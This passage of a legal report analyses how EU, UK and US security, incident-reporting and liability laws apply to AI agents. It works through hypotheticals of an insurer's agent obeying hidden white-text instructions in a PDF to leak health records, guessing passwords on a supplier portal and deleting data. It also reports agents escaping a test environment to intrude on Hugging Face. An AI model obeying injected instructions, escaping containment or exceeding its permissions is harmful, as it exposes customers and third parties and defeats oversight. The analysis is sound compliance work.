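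The joint guidance also says that when an agent is uncertain, it should stop by default and refer the matter to a person, and that agents should not be able to alter their own logs. DORA requires the insurer to test its response and recovery plans, which should include this one. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) recommends exercises in which lawyers, engineers, security staff and executives rehearse what to do when an agent misuses credentials or enters a third party's systems. An exercise might reveal that only the vendor can revoke the agent's keys and that the vendor's support desk closes at 6 p.m.

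### The email with hidden instructions

A claimant emails the insurer a physiotherapy bill as a PDF. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on the white page, to verify the bill by sending the clinic's last ten patient files to an address that looks like the clinic's. The agent finds the files and sends them, giving a stranger ten customers' health records.

Under Article 32, the insurer has to prove that its measures were appropriate, even though it was the victim of a crime and nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. It cannot call the attack unforeseeable, because the joint guidance specifically mentions malicious emails that deceive agents monitoring a mailbox, and the EchoLeak flaw had already made such an attack possible against Microsoft's Copilot.

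The outcome would probably depend on the agent's permissions. Suppose the agent could read every customer's file and email any address. Two ordinary restrictions would have prevented the leak: an access key limited to the claimant's records, and a mail server that held back attachments to unknown addresses. Both use existing technology and cost little compared with the harm from exposing health records. The insurer would probably have breached Article 32. It would also have breached DORA's rule on least privilege, which applies whether or not an attack succeeds.

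Suppose the insurer had both restrictions in place, and the hidden text only caused the agent to send the claimant's own address and policy number to a clinic already on the approved list. That is still a leak, and the insurer may have to report it. But the insurer could show that it had anticipated the attack and limited the damage, which is what the law requires when a weakness can't be fully fixed.

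As a processor, the vendor has its own duty under Article 32. If its product gave every new agent access to the whole database by default, the vendor could not simply blame the insurer for not changing the setting. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require secure default settings, but only if the agent is a product under the Act. Even if the same files leaked, that duty would not apply to a vendor that supplies the agent purely through a web browser.

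### Protecting outsiders from the agent

The laws work reasonably well for the leaked files because the insurer held the data, but they are much less useful when the agent harms someone else's system. If the hidden text had instead contained an instruction to try common passwords on a supplier's portal, and the agent had followed it and got in, the insurer's records would be intact and its services would be running normally.

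Article 32 protects the personal data that the insurer processes. If the agent copied customer data from the portal, the insurer would have to keep its unlawful copy secure, but Article 32 would not clearly have required it to prevent the break-in. DORA covers the financial firm's own resilience. NIS2 comes closer to covering harm to outsiders, because its Article 21 mentions the effects of incidents on customers and on other services. However, the risks that an organisation must manage under NIS2 are those to the systems it uses. That wording does not easily cover an agent that attacks an unrelated third party while its owner's systems work perfectly. Part 500 and the HIPAA and GLBA rules likewise protect the regulated firm's own systems and the information it holds.

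Mishcon de Reya takes a different view, writing that EU and UK security duties for agents focus mainly on risks to users and others outside the provider, whereas ordinary corporate security protects the company. This fairly describes product law, which requires a vendor to protect its customers, and the GDPR, which exists to protect individuals rather than the companies that hold their data. But these laws mainly protect outsiders who use the product or whose data the company holds, and the supplier in the example falls into neither group.

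One exception is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to minimise their products' negative effects on the availability of services on other devices and networks. This would cover an agent that floods a supplier's portal with requests until the portal fails, but not one that copies the supplier's files, because the portal would remain available. The AI Act's duties on the most capable models also extend to harm to the public, but they bind the model provider, not the insurer.

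The official guidance covers this risk better than the binding law. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, lists sandboxing among the NCSC's main recommendations. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, so it can protect outsiders as well as the company that runs the agent. The insurer could sandbox its agent by letting it connect only to approved portals, at a limited rate and with the passwords it has been given. The insurer has its own reason to limit where the agent connects, because this also makes it harder for an attacker to get data out. It has much less reason to stop the agent from guessing passwords on an approved portal, and few of the security laws above would require it to.

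## Which agent incidents must be reported, and how fast

If the German health insurer's claims agent guessed its way into a supplier's portal, the insurer might not have to tell the supplier. Reporting laws mostly bind the organisation whose own data, services or products an incident affects, so the supplier would have to discover the break-in itself. Some newer AI laws require the company whose model or system caused the harm to report it, but so far they apply only to developers of the most capable models.

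### Four kinds of reportable event

EU law imposes duties to report personal data breaches, significant cyber incidents, actively exploited vulnerabilities in products, and serious AI incidents. One act by an agent can trigger several of these duties.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of them or access to them. HSF Kramer points out that this definition has never required a human attacker. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also counts loss of access as a breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database therefore causes a breach even if no outsider sees a record.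 Even a temporary loss can be reportable, as when a hospital cannot open critical patient data. The board contrasts this with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours.

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. DORA has a separate test for financial firms. An incident is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or crosses at least two thresholds. These thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, costs above 100,000 euros, effects on more than 10% of the clients using the service, and a loss of data that impairs the firm's ability to meet regulatory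 requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability in its product once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The term "malicious actor" describes a criminal who hides instructions in an email, but it fits poorly when an agent exploits a flaw just to finish its task, because nobody may have meant any harm. The manufacturer might still have to report such a case as a severe incident affecting the product's security, a category that does not require malice. Both duties took effect in September 2026 and also cover products sold before then.

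The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

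The third item is the hardest to apply, because data protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU. The European Commission planned to develop guidance in 2026 on reporting serious incidents, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026).

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on a public form, the 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's "critical safety incidents" are extreme events, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test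 designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York amended its Act in 2026 to follow California's closely.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | The people affected | The breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
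| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential or important entity | National incident response team or authority | Significant incident | Warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm | Financial regulator | Major incident | Four hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; second report within a further 72 hours; final report a month after that |
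| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | National incident response team and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours and 72 hours after becoming aware; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or a month after the 72-hour notification (incident) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
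| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that signed its safety chapter | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving the model | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
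| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company | Public filing | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

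The UK kept the 72-hour reporting deadline from the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) in its own version of the law. The NIS Regulations 2018 also allow 72 hours, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a first notice within 24 hours.

Short deadlines force companies to describe an incident before they understand it. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first filing may become the official record against which authorities judge every later account. A deployer that files an early report should therefore separate what it can prove with logs from what the agent wrote about its own actions. The first organisation to know about an incident is often a data centre, which has few duties of its own under product law. A company that hosts an agent could be in the same position.

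### When a company is aware of what its agent did

Most of the deadlines start when an organisation becomes "aware". Under the EDPB guidelines, a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly whether a breach has happened. An unread entry in an agent's log probably does not start the insurer's 72 hours, because a company becomes aware of things through its people.

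But an insurer gains little by leaving its logs unread. The guidelines treat the ability to detect a breach promptly as an essential part of security, and mention software that analyses logs and raises alerts. If an agent can send out thousands of files without anyone noticing, the insurer may have breached Article 32. If an alert goes off and nobody follows it up, the authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify. The maximum fine for that is 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

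Agents also write summaries of their work. Suppose the claims agent writes in its Saturday summary that it "shared customer files with a clinic", and sends the summary to a claims handler's inbox. A regulator could treat the summary as an initial alert that the insurer had to investigate as soon as possible, even though the handler was at home.

Sometimes only the vendor has the logs. As a processor, the vendor must tell the insurer of any breach without undue delay and without first assessing the risk. In the EDPB's view, the insurer is in principle aware of the breach once the vendor has told it. The GDPR doesn't say how many hours the vendor has to do this, and a model provider acting as a sub-processor adds another notification step. The insurer should therefore set a deadline in its contracts.

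US health law is stricter about unread logs. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known through reasonable diligence. The organisation then has at most 60 days to tell the patients.

### Whether an authorised agent can cause a breach

An agent that leaks data often uses access its deployer gave it. It logs in with its own account, opens files it has permission to open and sends an email, which is part of its job. The deployer's insurer might argue that there was no security failure.

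That argument is weak if the files reach an outsider. The insurer authorised the agent to send email, but not to disclose those files to that person. Under the EDPB's guidelines, security incidents include internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as external attacks. In a separate set of examples from 2021, the board found a breach where a departing employee copied customer data that he could lawfully use for his job.

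Misuse that stays inside the company is harder to classify. When the claims agent read a customer's therapy notes to judge a dental bill, no outsider saw them. If the agent got round a restriction the insurer had placed on those notes, the access was unauthorised and the insurer has a breach to assess. If the insurer had given the agent access to the whole database, reading the notes was unlawful but arguably authorised. One passage in the guidelines supports treating this as a breach too, because its description of unlawful processing includes any processing that violates the GDPR. But under the same guidelines every personal data breach is a security incident, and an excessive search within the agent's permissions is hard to describe as one.

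Oddly, the narrower reading gives an insurer with strict permissions more breaches to report than one with lax permissions, even if their agents read the same files. The lax insurer has still broken the rules on data minimisation and probably on security, but it may not have to tell anyone.

### Four thousand health records on a Friday night

A stranger emails an insurer's claims mailbox a bill with hidden instructions. At 22:00 on Friday, the insurer's AI agent follows them and sends 4,000 customers' health records to the stranger's address. Staff return on Monday.

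| Time | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 22:00 | The agent sends the records, and its log records the message | None, because no person knows |
| Monday, 09:00 | A claims handler sees the message in the sent folder and calls the security team | The insurer must investigate; it should assume that DORA's 24 hours have started |
| Monday, 11:00 | The security team confirms which files left | The GDPR's 72 hours start, at the latest |
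| Monday, 13:00 | The insurer classifies the incident as major | DORA's four hours start |
| Monday, 17:00 | The first notice to BaFin, the financial regulator, is due | DORA's next 72 hours start when the insurer sends it |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The notice to the data protection authority is due | |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The second report to BaFin is due, if the first went out at 17:00 on Monday | The final report is due a month after the second |

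The incident is major under DORA because it affects claims handling, a critical service, and crosses at least two thresholds. The insurer has lost control of health data in a way that impairs its compliance with the law. The incident has also lasted more than 24 hours, since DORA measures duration from when an incident occurs and nobody noticed this one for 59 hours. The time the log entry went unread therefore helps make the incident reportable under DORA, even though the entry does not start the GDPR's deadline. Because these two thresholds are enough, the insurer need not decide whether a stranger who never logged in has carried out a "malicious and unauthorised access".

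The insurer does not have to finish its investigation by Thursday. Its notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The remaining details can follow in phases. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines on examples* adds that a controller should not delay the notice until it has fully assessed the risk.

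Article 34 sets no fixed number of hours for telling customers, but the insurer should not wait until Thursday. Someone deliberately obtained their health records, so fraud or blackmail is a real possibility. If the insurer had instead sent the files to a hospital by mistake, and the hospital had confirmed that it deleted them, the insurer could argue that the risk was much lower.

The vendor may have to report as well. If NIS2 covers it as a cloud or managed service provider, an implementing regulation treats a suspected malicious compromise of its service's data as a significant incident, so the vendor must give a warning within 24 hours of learning of the leak. If the insurer installed the agent as a product, the Cyber Resilience Act may also apply. Read literally, the Act treats a successful prompt injection as an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers could have to report the same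 unfixable weakness repeatedly. Authorities will probably look for a narrower reading.

The AI Act would not require a report from the vendor, because the claims agent is not a high-risk system.

If the security team had been on duty and confirmed the leak by 23:00 on Friday, the notice to the data protection authority would have been due at 23:00 on Monday, since the 72 hours include weekends. The insurer would have had an earlier deadline, but it could have stopped the agent and warned its customers two days sooner.

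### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

Hugging Face's duties as the victim of the July 2026 intrusion did not depend on who had attacked it. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) dates the detection to around 13–14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. If Hugging Face had established on 14 July that the agents had reached personal data covered by the GDPR, its notice would have been due 72 hours later, on 17 July, while the attacker was still unknown. On 16 July it said publicly that it was still assessing whether the intrusion affected partner or customer data, so the 72 hours may not have started by then.

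Article 33 does not require a victim to identify its attacker. Cameron argues in *The five-day gap* that many decisions after an incident, including whether and when to notify, depend on knowing what kind of attacker was responsible, and he is right that a victim may have to report before it can find out. But knowing the attacker's identity mainly helps the victim assess the risk, because data held by a laboratory that will delete them are less dangerous than data held by a criminal.

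NIS2, where it applies, treats an unknown attacker similarly. In the first warning, the organisation only has to indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A victim that reports such a suspicion has complied even if the attacker turns out to be an agent that nobody told to attack.

OpenAI's duties were less clear. Zick considers it unsettled whether a company must give notice when its AI system causes a breach at a third party. The GDPR is clearer, because Article 33 requires the controller of the compromised data to give notice, and Hugging Face controlled the data on its servers. Even if OpenAI became the controller of any personal data its agents copied, the breach of security had taken place at Hugging Face.

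The SEC's rule would not have filled the gap, even for a listed company. It covers an unauthorised event "conducted through" a company's information systems only if the event endangers that company's own systems or information, so an agent's attack on outsiders would not be enough by itself. The filing is also meant to inform investors.

Article 55 of the AI Act is the most likely source of a duty for OpenAI to report the intrusion. The exclusion for research before release probably did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. But the duty applies only if the intrusion was a serious incident. It caused no known death or injury and no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and copying private code is not clearly serious harm to property.

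The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, covers the intrusion better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, so a first report to the AI Office would have been due no later than 25 July. However, a regulator could not fine OpenAI merely for breaching the code.

California's SB 53 probably required no report. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The closest reporting category covers models that deceive their developers. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of the test software, not an escape. But breaking out of a closed environment is not obviously deception, and the law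 also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the attack by itself, but two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's agents entered had not. Without a warning, such a victim is unaware of the breach, so its own duty to notify the authority and its customers does not begin. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller becomes aware of a breach when a third party gives it clear evidence. The agent's operator may therefore be the only one able to trigger the victim's duties, but the main reporting laws do not require it to warn the victim.

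Reporting near misses is mostly voluntary too. If the insurer's mail server had blocked the message with the 4,000 records, no outsider would have received them, and the insurer would probably not have had to report anything. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act let organisations report near misses but do not oblige them to. NIS2 does require organisations to report incidents "capable of causing" severe harm, but only once something has compromised data or services. In May, OpenAI's staff saw that an agent had reached the internet without permission. This was arguably the best warning of the July intrusion, but no law clearly required them to report it.

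Other incidents cause real harm but are too small, or of the wrong kind, to fall under the main reporting rules. Forty small false claims would cost the insurer 19,600 euros, well below DORA's cost threshold. DORA does add up incidents that recur within six months and appear to have the same root cause, but together they must still meet the test for a major incident. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police compromised no data and interrupted no service, so it fell outside all the main categories of reportable incident.

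In practice, providers will not have to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems under Article 73 of the AI Act before December 2027. The AI Omnibus left the article's start date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. This also delays the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. The exemption for systems already on the market covers both duties. If an agent that ranks job applicants discriminates on a large scale in the meantime, people can complain under equality and data protection law, but the provider does not have to report it under the AI Act.

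### The proposed single reporting point

A company may have to report one incident to several authorities, sending similar facts in different formats. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would create a single entry point for these reports, which Alston & Bird describes as a central platform run by ENISA. The member states instead want each country to have its own entry point, according to the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that an EU-level information point would accompany the national ones. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

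The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, shows how the national version could work. One notification would reach all of a country's competent authorities under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws, on digital identity and critical infrastructure. Countries would have 30 months after the regulation enters into force to start using the system. The draft leaves out reports under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, the two laws most likely to apply to an agent's provider. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, asks lawmakers to include both and align the deadlines in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026).

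A shared form would save work but would not merge the separate reporting duties. White & Case (2026) therefore expects the form to have a limited effect, and adds that companies would still risk parallel enforcement by regulators in several countries.

Under the same package, controllers would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, according to Conventus Law's summary of the Commission's proposal. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council's position also includes the 96-hour deadline. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

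The higher threshold would spare authorities many trivial notices, but they would also miss small agent failures that might reveal a pattern. The insurer would still have to report the incident involving the 4,000 health records, but its deadline would move from 11:00 on Thursday to 11:00 on Friday. If its agent sent one claimant's address and policy number to the wrong clinic, the insurer would probably only have to record the leak in its own files.

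## Who pays for damage an agent causes

A company that reports its agent's mistake on time may still owe money to the people the mistake harmed. Those people need a legal ground for a claim, usually contract, negligence or product liability. An employer's vicarious liability for its staff does not easily extend to software.

Suppose the German health insurer installs a new claims agent that its vendor first released in January 2027. Over one weekend, the agent pays 900 claims of 400 euros each that the customers' policies do not cover, a total of 360,000 euros. Each payment is below the 500-euro limit, so no claims handler sees it. While fetching an invoice from a supplier's portal, the agent also wipes the supplier's order records. The supplier spends 80,000 euros rebuilding them and loses 40,000 euros in sales. The agent then deletes a customer's family photographs from an online folder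 that the customer connected to the insurer's app so that the agent could collect bills. A recovery firm charges the customer 900 euros to restore them.

### Negligence, element by element

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. In England and the US, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Germany's main tort provision, section 823 of the Civil Code, lists the interests it protects, such as health and property, but it also requires fault and causation.

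**Duty** is usually the easiest element to prove against a deployer. Under California's general rule, as restated in the Legislature's analysis of AB 316, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. An insurer whose agent works in a supplier's portal plainly has to take care not to damage the records there. The model provider's position is less certain because it doesn't know of the supplier, and a court may hesitate to give it a duty towards everyone any customer's agent might affect.

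**Breach** depends on what a reasonable company would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If an agent with permission to delete a supplier's records has a 2% chance of wiping them in a year, and the supplier would lose 120,000 euros, the expected loss is 2,400 euros a year. Asking the supplier for a read-only login might cost 200 euros, so under the Hand formula a company that didn't ask would be negligent. German courts weigh similar factors without the formula. The probability is the hardest figure to establish, because nobody has reliable data on how often agents cause such damage in ordinary offices.

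A claimant need not show that the defendant could have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns were foreseeable, and that was enough. So the insurer cannot defend itself by saying it had no idea why an agent would delete order records. Deletion by an agent with permission to delete has been a foreseeable kind of harm since Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025.

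Alston & Bird list facts that could help show a company's knowledge or intent under US hacking law: it ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls, did not respond to repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour, or knowingly granted excessive permissions. The same facts are more useful in a negligence case, because the claimant only has to show what a reasonable company would have known. Zick argues that OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face intrusion "begins to look like a failure to exercise reasonable care", because it chose to disable its safety filters and to run models with offensive abilities in an environment that did not contain them. OpenAI could reply that its agents escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about, and that a court must judge its precautions without hindsight. However, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in May, which weakens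 that reply.

Causation is easy to prove when the missing precaution was a limit on the agent's permissions. For example, a read-only login would have stopped the agent from deleting records, whatever the model did. Causation is much harder to prove when the complaint is about the model itself. A claimant who alleges careless training has to show that a better-trained model would probably not have deleted the records, and running the same task again may produce a different result each time. If the agent caused the damage by following an instruction hidden by an outsider, the defendant may argue that the outsider was the real cause. Courts usually reject that argument when the missing precaution was meant to prevent such interference.

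Several companies may have contributed to the damage. The vendor may have enabled deletion by default, the insurer may have left it on, and the model provider may have updated the model on the Friday. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that duties to pass on information do not solve it. German and English law generally let a claimant recover all of an indivisible loss from any company at fault, which can then seek contributions from the others. But the claimant must first prove that at least one of them was careless, and each company may hold a different part of the logs.

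The limits on **recoverable loss** exclude much of the harm office agents cause. Negligence law seldom compensates pure financial loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable to an English steelworks. The owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on later batches it could not melt while the power was off. Section 823 of the German Civil Code similarly omits pure financial loss from its main list of protected interests. The exceptions mostly concern people who relied on a professional's statement or had some other special relationship with the defendant.

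Deleted data do not fit clearly into either category. A court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that wiping data from a drive damages the drive owner's property. A supplier that rents its storage from a cloud company does not own the drive, and German lawyers disagree about whether section 823 protects the supplier.

An agent may also cause harm even when everyone responsible for it has taken reasonable care. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if such care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. For example, if good precautions reduced harmful errors to one in 100,000 actions, agents that together took a billion actions a year would still make 10,000 such errors. The victims could not recover damages in negligence, because nobody had been careless.

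### What AB 316 changes in California

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the section covers every kind of harm and applies to deployers as well as developers.

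The law firm Baker Botts calls the section's prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section does not itself create liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 bars a deployer from arguing that the agent caused the damage by itself, but still allows the similar argument that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. Most well-advised defendants will make the second argument anyway, so the law probably matters more when a jury divides up the blame. California juries can assign percentages of fault to different parties, and a defendant might otherwise have asked for 60% to be assigned to the agent, which cannot pay. Under AB 316, that share has to go to someone who can be sued.

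### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product pays for certain kinds of damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive explicitly covers software, whereas lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the way a provider delivers the software makes no difference. A hosted agent is therefore a product under the directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it.

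The vendor is the manufacturer of the claims agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. The model provider may be liable as the manufacturer of a component, because components include digital services that a product needs in order to work. The provider can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

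A deployer that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. However, the directive defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product "for their own use", and it applies from the product's first commercial use. An insurer that built its own agent could therefore be liable to a customer as the manufacturer, as could one that substantially modified a vendor's agent without the vendor's consent. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) treats tools that a business builds purely for its own use as outside the rules, but the directive's definition makes that doubtful.

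#### Defect and proof

A product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law requires. People may rightly expect, for example, that a tool for collecting bills will not delete a folder of photographs. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, the effect of other connected products and any ability to keep learning after release. A single wrong action does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never makes mistakes.

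Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence will rarely help with prompt injection, because researchers have described it for years. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. A manufacturer that still controls its software remains responsible for defects that later updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

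The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
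- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

These rules fit agents fairly well but have two weaknesses. Disclosure covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a customer who sues the vendor may not get logs that only the insurer holds. The presumption about safety rules will also help little at first, because the AI Act's high-risk duties and most of the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until December 2027 or later.

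#### Whose losses count

Only natural persons can claim, though others can sue on their behalf, and an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over their claim. The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. Financial loss counts only if it results from covered damage.

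The customer's photographs are therefore covered, but the supplier's order records and the insurer's wrong payments are not. Januschewsky notes that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage no longer applies, which matters for private data because the sums are often small. A contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. In most cases, the right to sue ends ten years after the product's release.

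#### National law on 9 December 2026

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products released on or after that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes a May 2026 correction to the original text, which covered only products released "after 9 December" and so left those released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. An older agent can still come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, because the recitals then treat it as newly released.

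Januschewsky reports that on 8 October the Bundestag passed Germany's bill to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive, as scheduled (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and there was still no government bill on 4 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in the summer that many states were not progressing, and that the published drafts already differed from one another even though the directive forbids both stricter and looser national rules. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains, but the rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose application to software is uncertain.

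When a country is late in passing the law that implements a directive, injured people are worse off, because a private person cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. An Austrian customer would have to rely on the old statute, ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, or seek damages from the state.

#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

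A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Companies as well as consumers could have used it.

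The proposal would have given the supplier limited help. The claims agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if a court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also left pure financial loss to national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility along the supply chain. The European Parliament is divided over reviving the proposal.

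### What contracts and insurance do with the rest

Contract law compensates financial loss, so for most business users the contract with the vendor matters more than either form of tort liability. That contract usually favours the vendor. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025, for example, limited each party's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions, and excluded liability for lost profits and lost data. They also contained an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders), but it concerned intellectual property claims and would have been of little help to a customer whose agent had wiped a supplier's records.

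German law limits such clauses. A company's standard terms cannot exclude its liability for gross negligence, even towards another business, or cap its liability for breaching an essential duty below the typical, foreseeable loss. A cap that the parties really negotiated is much safer for the vendor, as is a contract under US law.

Zick advises customers to negotiate clauses on containment, kill switches, human approval for privileged actions, cooperation after an incident and indemnities. This is good advice for a large insurer, but a small firm that accepts standard terms online cannot negotiate them.

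Companies also use their terms to pass losses to consumers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses. This is similar to an existing US rule, under which protection against unauthorised transfers generally does not cover transfers by a person the customer gave access to. It is unclear whether that rule covers an agent, because an agent is not a person, though the company operating it is. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) raises the same issue about the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI are building, and asks why anyone would trust them if Visa will not take responsibility for an unwanted purchase.

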